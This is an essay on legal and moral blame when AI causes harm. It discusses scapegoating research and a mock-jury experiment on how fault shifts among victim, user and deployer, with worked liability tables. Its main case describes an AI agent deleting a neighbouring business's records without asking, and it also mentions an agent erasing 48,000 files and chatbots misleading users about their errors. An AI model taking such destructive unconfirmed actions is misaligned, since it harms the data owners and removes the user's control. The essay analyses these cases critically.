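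People are quicker to complain in the middle of a conversation. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (2025), a thesis based on real chats, describes users who corrected a chatbot's false claims, tested it with questions they could already answer, asked it to explain its errors and complained to it. They treated it both as a faulty tool and as someone who owed them an explanation. The chatbots tended to mirror the user's accusation without memory of what had gone wrong, so their replies could mislead. These users were dealing with an error as it happened, while the survey asked people for a general view of their own responsibility, and a person can easily hold both attitudes.

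### Is blaming the AI scapegoating?

Critics worry that blaming AI makes it a scapegoat for more powerful parties, letting engineers, managers and companies avoid questions about their own decisions. Friedman and Millett drew a similar lesson from their interviews and advised designers to build systems that make clear which human is responsible for the consequences of using them.

Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports some evidence for the worry. Participants in an experiment read about wrongs involving AI, such as racist automatic labels on photographs. When they saw the AI as having a more human-like mind, they blamed it more and the company less. The researcher sometimes encouraged that impression by giving the AI a name, an age and hobbies. A company could therefore deflect some blame, even unintentionally, by giving its product a personality.

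The mushroom experiments suggest otherwise. If people were using the AI as a scapegoat for themselves, those who blamed it more should have blamed themselves less, but the two ratings were unrelated. People who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more. The results may differ partly because participants in the photograph study had to divide blame, so giving more to the AI left less for others, while the mushroom participants rated each party separately. Courts that divide damages by percentage are closer to the photograph study, so scapegoating may be a greater danger in those courts than in ordinary conversation.

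Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, agree that an AI cannot be morally responsible, but argue that blaming it can help locate what went wrong. They distinguish three kinds of complaint. "I don't know how it works" suggests that the system is too opaque. "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that it has taken too much control from people. "It should never allow that to happen" suggests that it has crossed a moral or safety boundary, and that its makers need to reconsider what it may do.

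This works quite well for agents that delete files. Someone who complains that they could not stop a deletion is describing a real fault, which a company can fix with a delay or a trash folder. If the company dismisses the complaint as user error, or as a silly way to talk about software, it may not look for that fix.

But blame is a noisy signal. Henry's rating fell by 22 points when the story described the AI as two parts, although he had done the same thing. Giving the AI a name and some hobbies can also change whom people blame, even when the software stays the same. Complaints also come from people who have noticed the harm and have time to write about it. Complaints are a good reason to investigate, but the conclusions should rest on logs, permissions and tests of the product.

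Many of these disputes also don't fit the scapegoating theory, because the company holds people responsible rather than the AI. Killoran and Park's main example is a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, which families accuse of denying necessary care by using an algorithm with a 90 percent error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made the decisions. Amazon likewise attributed its outage to user error and "not AI". Air Canada did try to blame its chatbot, but a company that sells AI usually has more to gain by defending the product and blaming a person.

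A user or employee can be as convenient a scapegoat as an algorithm but, unlike an algorithm, can lose money or a job. Blaming the AI at least directs attention to the product, so an investigator can ask who chose its defaults and who tested it. An inquiry that blames the user, even correctly, often ends before anyone asks those questions.

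## A mock-jury experiment on fault when the AI cannot be sued

A juror who thinks an AI system was partly to blame for a loss cannot make the AI pay, because it is not a legal person. The juror has to assign the AI's share of the fault to someone else, such as the company that deployed it, the person who used it or even the victim. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where 199 people in the US would put that share. They registered their predictions before collecting any data.

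### Three rounds of dividing the fault

Participants first learned a simplified legal definition of fault. Conduct counted as fault only if it lacked reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. In a practice question, a thief had stolen a pensioner's benefits. The theft could not have happened if the man had died before retirement, but living that long did not count as fault because it is not careless. Publishing his Social Security number online met all three tests.

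Each participant then judged two of four invented cases. In one, a fan made several fake recordings of an influencer's voice, one with an AI system and the others with ordinary voice-cloning software. A scammer used one of the recordings to fake the influencer's kidnapping, but there was no evidence that it was the recording made with the AI system. In another, a man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast. In the third, an AI system reproduced a novelist's unpublished manuscript for strangers after an editor uploaded it. In the last, an AI system deleted a shop's records. In every case, the victim lost $100,000 and none of the parties on trial meant any harm.

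Participants divided the fault three times:

1. They split 100 percent among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI.
2. They split it again among the victim, the deployer and the user, because the AI could not bear legal fault.
3. They split it once more after learning a legal rule on compensation, while the form showed what their percentages meant in dollars.

### A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix a website

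The case of the deleted records is the closest to a misread request. Mr V, who owned an online electronics store, suggested to his neighbour Mr U, a restaurant owner, that their businesses save money by sharing a server for their websites. Mr V set up and managed the account, which had a single shared password. He stored both businesses' data there without labelling the files by owner or purpose. The server provider emailed him twice to recommend using its free backup feature and labelling the data more clearly, but he did neither.

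Mr U gave the password to an AI system called GenAIZ and told it, "Fix my restaurant's website; it has been slow all week!" He did not mention that the server also held Mr V's data. GenAIZ found the server full. Because complaints about food deliveries must be resolved within two days, it assumed that all ordering and delivery data older than a week was irrelevant and deleted it without asking. Most of the deleted data belonged to Mr V's electronics store. For months Mr V could not process pre-orders, returns or repairs, which cost him $100,000 in lost profits and the expense of reconstructing the data. He sued Mr U and Z Inc., the company that developed and deployed GenAIZ.

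GenAIZ made an interpretation error. A one-week limit makes sense for lunch orders but not for a laptop awaiting repair, and a competent human assistant would have looked at the files or asked. Mr U's request was incomplete, and the password gave GenAIZ access to far more than the restaurant's website. He made no checking error, because GenAIZ never showed him what it was about to delete. Like the developer who lost 48,000 files to Claude Code, Mr V had no backup, but he had not asked the AI for anything.

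The participants also read one-line facts about each party. Mr V had assured Mr U, who had no technical skills, that he would manage the server properly. Z Inc. had no duty to check who owned the data, but could easily have made GenAIZ ask before deleting files. The researchers designed the case so that Mr V would deserve about half the fault and Z Inc. about a quarter. In the second round, participants gave Mr V 41 percent of the fault on average. That is a lot for someone who never used the AI, but he had broken a promise and ignored two warnings, so we can infer little from it about more careful victims.

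### Most participants did not blame the AI

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention check in both their cases, 69 (36 percent) assigned the AI some fault in at least one. The AI received some fault in 37 percent of judgements about the deleted data and 40 percent of those about the manuscript, but in only 16 percent for the fake kidnapping and 10 percent for the diet plan, where the facts showed that the deployer had not caused the harm.

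The AI in the bank robbery experiment got far more blame, but it had chosen a crime, and participants could blame it without blaming Henry Brown any less. When people apply a legal test to an innocent misreading and have only 100 points of blame to divide, they mostly give the AI none.

Those who did blame GenAIZ saw its role differently. One juror gave it 65 percent because it had deleted business data "without checking with anyone first", and did not want to separately blame Z Inc., which had not been directly involved. Another gave it 35 percent but wrote that it could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to". When the AI is removed from the form, the deployer is an obvious place for the second juror to move its share, but the first juror has no obvious alternative.

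Participants who thought the AI systems in their own lives could plan or feel did not blame the AI noticeably more, whereas participants in the photograph experiment who saw its AI as human-like did blame it more.

### Two measures of blame leakage

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when fault moves from the AI to the user or the victim instead of to the deployer. For their absolute measure of leakage, they assume the deployer should absorb all of the AI's fault. For their proportional measure, they assume the other three shares should grow at the same rate until they add up to 100.

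In the first round, three participants each assigned 10 percent of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. In the second round, one moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Another divided it in proportion to the other parties' first-round shares, which gave the victim 12 percent, the deployer 47 and the user 41, after rounding. The third, P033, assigned 25 percent to the victim, 30 to the deployer and 45 to the user.

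| Percentage of fault | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round (AI: 15) | 10 | 40 | 35 |
| Deployer absorbs the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| All three shares grow in proportion | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 |
| P033's second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 |

On the absolute measure, P033's leakage is 25 points, the sum of the victim's 15-point increase and the user's 10-point increase. This is more than the AI's original 15 points because P033 also took 10 points from the deployer.

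For the proportional measure, we divide each first-round share by 0.85, because the three shares totaled 85 percent. This gives the victim 11.8 percent and the user 41.2 percent. P033 gave the victim 13.2 points more than the rescaled share and the user 3.8 points more, for a total leakage of 17 points. Rescaling explains most of the user's increase but very little of the victim's. The participant who gave 12, 47 and 41 shows 8 points of leakage on the absolute measure and none on the proportional one.

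Nguyen and colleagues applied both measures to the judgements that had given the AI some fault, ignoring very small changes.

| Who received the leaked blame | Absolute measure | Proportional measure |
|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 23 | 10 |
| User only | 31 | 13 |
| Both | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 71 of 97 (73%) | 26 of 95 (27%) |

The proportional column leaves out two judgements that gave the AI all the fault, because the other shares were zero and could not be rescaled.

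The 73 percent figure depends on the assumption that the deployer should bear the AI's whole share of fault. One legal argument for this is that an employer generally answers for an employee's whole share, so a company that replaces staff with an AI should perhaps answer for the AI too. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer, and the court added the two together. Another argument is that a company can insure against harm from its product and spread the cost over all its customers.

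Nguyen and colleagues do not commit to this assumption, and a juror could reasonably reject it. GenAIZ deleted the wrong records partly because Mr U had not mentioned his neighbour's data. A juror might sensibly move some of GenAIZ's share to Mr U for that reason, but the absolute measure counts this as leakage.

The proportional measure seems more neutral, and American courts usually use the same method to reallocate the share of a party who cannot pay. But it can miss the clearest cases of leakage. Suppose a juror gives GenAIZ 65 percent, Mr V 20, Mr U 15 and Z Inc. nothing. Rescaling the other shares gives Mr V 57 percent, Mr U 43 and Z Inc. still nothing. If the juror then enters those figures, leakage is zero by the proportional measure, even though the company whose product deleted the data bears none of the fault.

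Some participants may also have changed their minds between rounds. The study cannot rule this out because it had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still on the form. It does show that jurors often fail to pass the AI's fault on to its company. Users received some of that fault slightly more often than victims did, so they may become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

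### What the percentages mean for a $100,000 loss

A victim's own fault can reduce a claim or bar it entirely, depending on the legal rule. In most US states, a victim who is 10 percent at fault for a $100,000 loss can still claim up to $90,000. Under *contributory negligence*, the same victim gets nothing, because even slight fault bars a claim, as Crenshaw explains in *Fault Lines*. Only Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia keep this rule, although Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence Comparative Fault Laws Chart* (2018, updated June 2026) notes that the District now treats pedestrians and cyclists more leniently. Many other states bar a claim only when the victim's share of the fault reaches 50 or 51 percent.

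Other rules govern what happens when one of two defendants cannot pay. Suppose damages are $100,000, the victim is 10 percent at fault, the deployer 20 percent and the user 70 percent, and the user has no money. Under *proportionate liability*, each defendant pays only its own share, so the victim gets $20,000. Tesla, for example, did not have to pay George McGee's share. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the full amount owed from either defendant, however small that defendant's share. Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* sets out this rule. The deployer would owe $90,000 and could try to recover $70,000 of it from the user. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with a large share of the fault, such as 51 percent or more.

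With the same penniless user, the three ways of reassigning the AI's fault in the manuscript case lead to these payments:

| Rule | Deployer absorbs the AI's share (10, 55, 35) | Shares grow in proportion (12, 47, 41) | P033's answer (25, 30, 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $55,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $88,000 | $75,000 |
| Joint and several liability from 51% | $90,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
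| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the third row, lowering the deployer's share of fault from 55 to 47 percent costs the victim $43,000. That is worrying because jurors' percentages are rough. Participants ranked the parties fairly consistently. When they thought one party had more of a duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, they gave it at least as much fault 84 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent if the shares were shuffled at random. But when they judged two parties identical in these respects, they gave them shares within ten points of each other only 37 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent by chance.

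### Few participants crossed a legal threshold

Nguyen and colleagues expected some participants to adjust their percentages in the third round to help the victim. They randomly assigned some people to learn a rule with a sharp threshold, and others to learn only rules under which payments change gradually. Of 258 judgements made under a threshold rule, 10 (3.9 percent) crossed the threshold, and 9 of those helped the victim. In the comparison group, 3 of 131 judgements (2.3 percent) crossed a threshold that the participants had not heard about. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Together, they made a judgement about 4 percentage points more likely to end on the victim's side of the threshold, with a margin of error from almost zero to almost 8 points.

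One juror in the data-loss case lowered Mr V's share from 50 to 49 percent but gave the same reasons as before, including the two ignored emails. Under the rule this juror had learned, the one-point change was worth $51,000 to Mr V. A juror in the manuscript case raised the deployer's share from 10 to 51 percent after assuming that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, although the case did not say so. None of the jurors who explained why they had moved a share across the threshold acknowledged the threshold.

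These low numbers are less reassuring than they seem. Only 137 of the 258 judgements began within the range that the researchers had chosen as a good test of temptation, and for contributory negligence only 14 of 58 did. Participants had also given percentages before they learned the rule, and the form reminded them of those answers. Real jurors who know the rule from the start can adjust their first answer to suit it without contradicting themselves.

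Real juries seem to adjust their findings of fault to affect whether the victim is compensated. *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes* (Best and Donohue, 2012) examined 823 American jury trials from 2001 and 2005. In states where a victim more than 50 percent at fault gets nothing, juries put the victim above 50 percent in 7.6 percent of trials. In states where such a victim still gets a reduced award, they did so in 21.9 percent. Part of the gap may arise because victims who expect to get nothing don't sue. But if that explained the whole gap, juries in the stricter states would have put the victim's fault below 40 percent in about 59 percent of trials, and they did so in 52 percent. The excess findings were between 40 and 50 percent, where a sympathetic jury would put a victim it wanted to compensate.

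Juries can also change the size of the award. For *The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold From Civil Juries* (1998), Leibman, Bennett and Fetter showed 489 students a four-hour video of a trial about a teenager's car crash, then had them deliberate in groups of six or seven. The juries that knew about a 51 percent bar put more fault on the defendants but awarded less money, so the total cost to defendants was about the same. Nguyen and colleagues ruled out this compromise by fixing the loss at $100,000.

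The participants also judged alone and online, after reading a paragraph about each case. All had at least a bachelor's degree, so they were better educated than most juries. In a real trial, Mr V's lawyer would argue that GenAIZ's actions were Z Inc.'s actions, and Z Inc.'s lawyer would keep bringing up the missing backup. Other jurors might talk someone like P033 out of assigning the AI's fault to the victim, or that juror might persuade them to do the same. We can't tell from the experiment which is more likely.

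### Would joint and several liability protect victims?

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when two or more parties deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and unintentionally cause a single harm that cannot be divided between them. They point out that Nevada and Oregon, which otherwise make each defendant pay only its own share, keep joint and several liability for some kinds of pollution.

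The proposal would help when the AI's share of fault shifts to a user who cannot pay. In P033's case, the victim would receive $75,000 instead of $30,000. It would not restore the money the victim lost because P033 also raised the victim's own share of fault. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not help in the 23 judgements where blame shifted only to the victim. It also fails when jurors assign no fault to the deployer, as the juror who blamed GenAIZ for acting alone might.

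The rule could hurt users too, because it covers anyone who used the AI carelessly. Suppose Z Inc. is a start-up that has gone bankrupt, and a jury puts 40 percent of the fault on Mr V, 50 percent on Z Inc. and 10 percent on Mr U, the restaurant owner. Mr U would owe $60,000 instead of $10,000. Limiting the rule to companies that supply AI would avoid this, and would still deal with the problem of a penniless user.

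Nguyen and colleagues argue that jurors would be unlikely to find an innocent company at fault just so that the victim gets paid. Their evidence is strongest on this point. Under joint and several liability, participants initially assigned the deployer no fault in 58 of 68 judgements, and changed that in only two of the 58. Still, those participants had already said in writing that the deployer was blameless, which a real jury would not have done. A company that a jury found 1 percent at fault could owe the whole award, which is a serious risk for a small developer. Nguyen and colleagues accept that this may slow innovation, but think that stronger incentives to prevent harm and insure against it outweigh this drawback.

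Colorado has chosen differently for discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems have influenced. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault and creates no new joint and several liability. It also generally voids contracts in which one of them promises to cover liability for the other's part in the discrimination.

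A more direct remedy for leakage would be to instruct jurors to treat the AI's conduct as the deployer's, as they would an employee's. This would also protect the victims whom joint and several liability leaves out. But a deployer might then pay for a misreading that the user caused, for example by giving the AI false information.

The interaction logs that Yao wants courts to use could help with that. Yao observes that tort law has long had ways to divide liability among several parties, but that debates about AI have neglected them because they lacked a method to separate what each party did. In the data-loss case, a log would show that Mr U asked for a faster website and that GenAIZ chose to delete old records without asking him. Jurors could then hold Z Inc. responsible for letting GenAIZ delete files without confirmation, and Mr U only for handing over the password without mentioning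 his neighbour's data.
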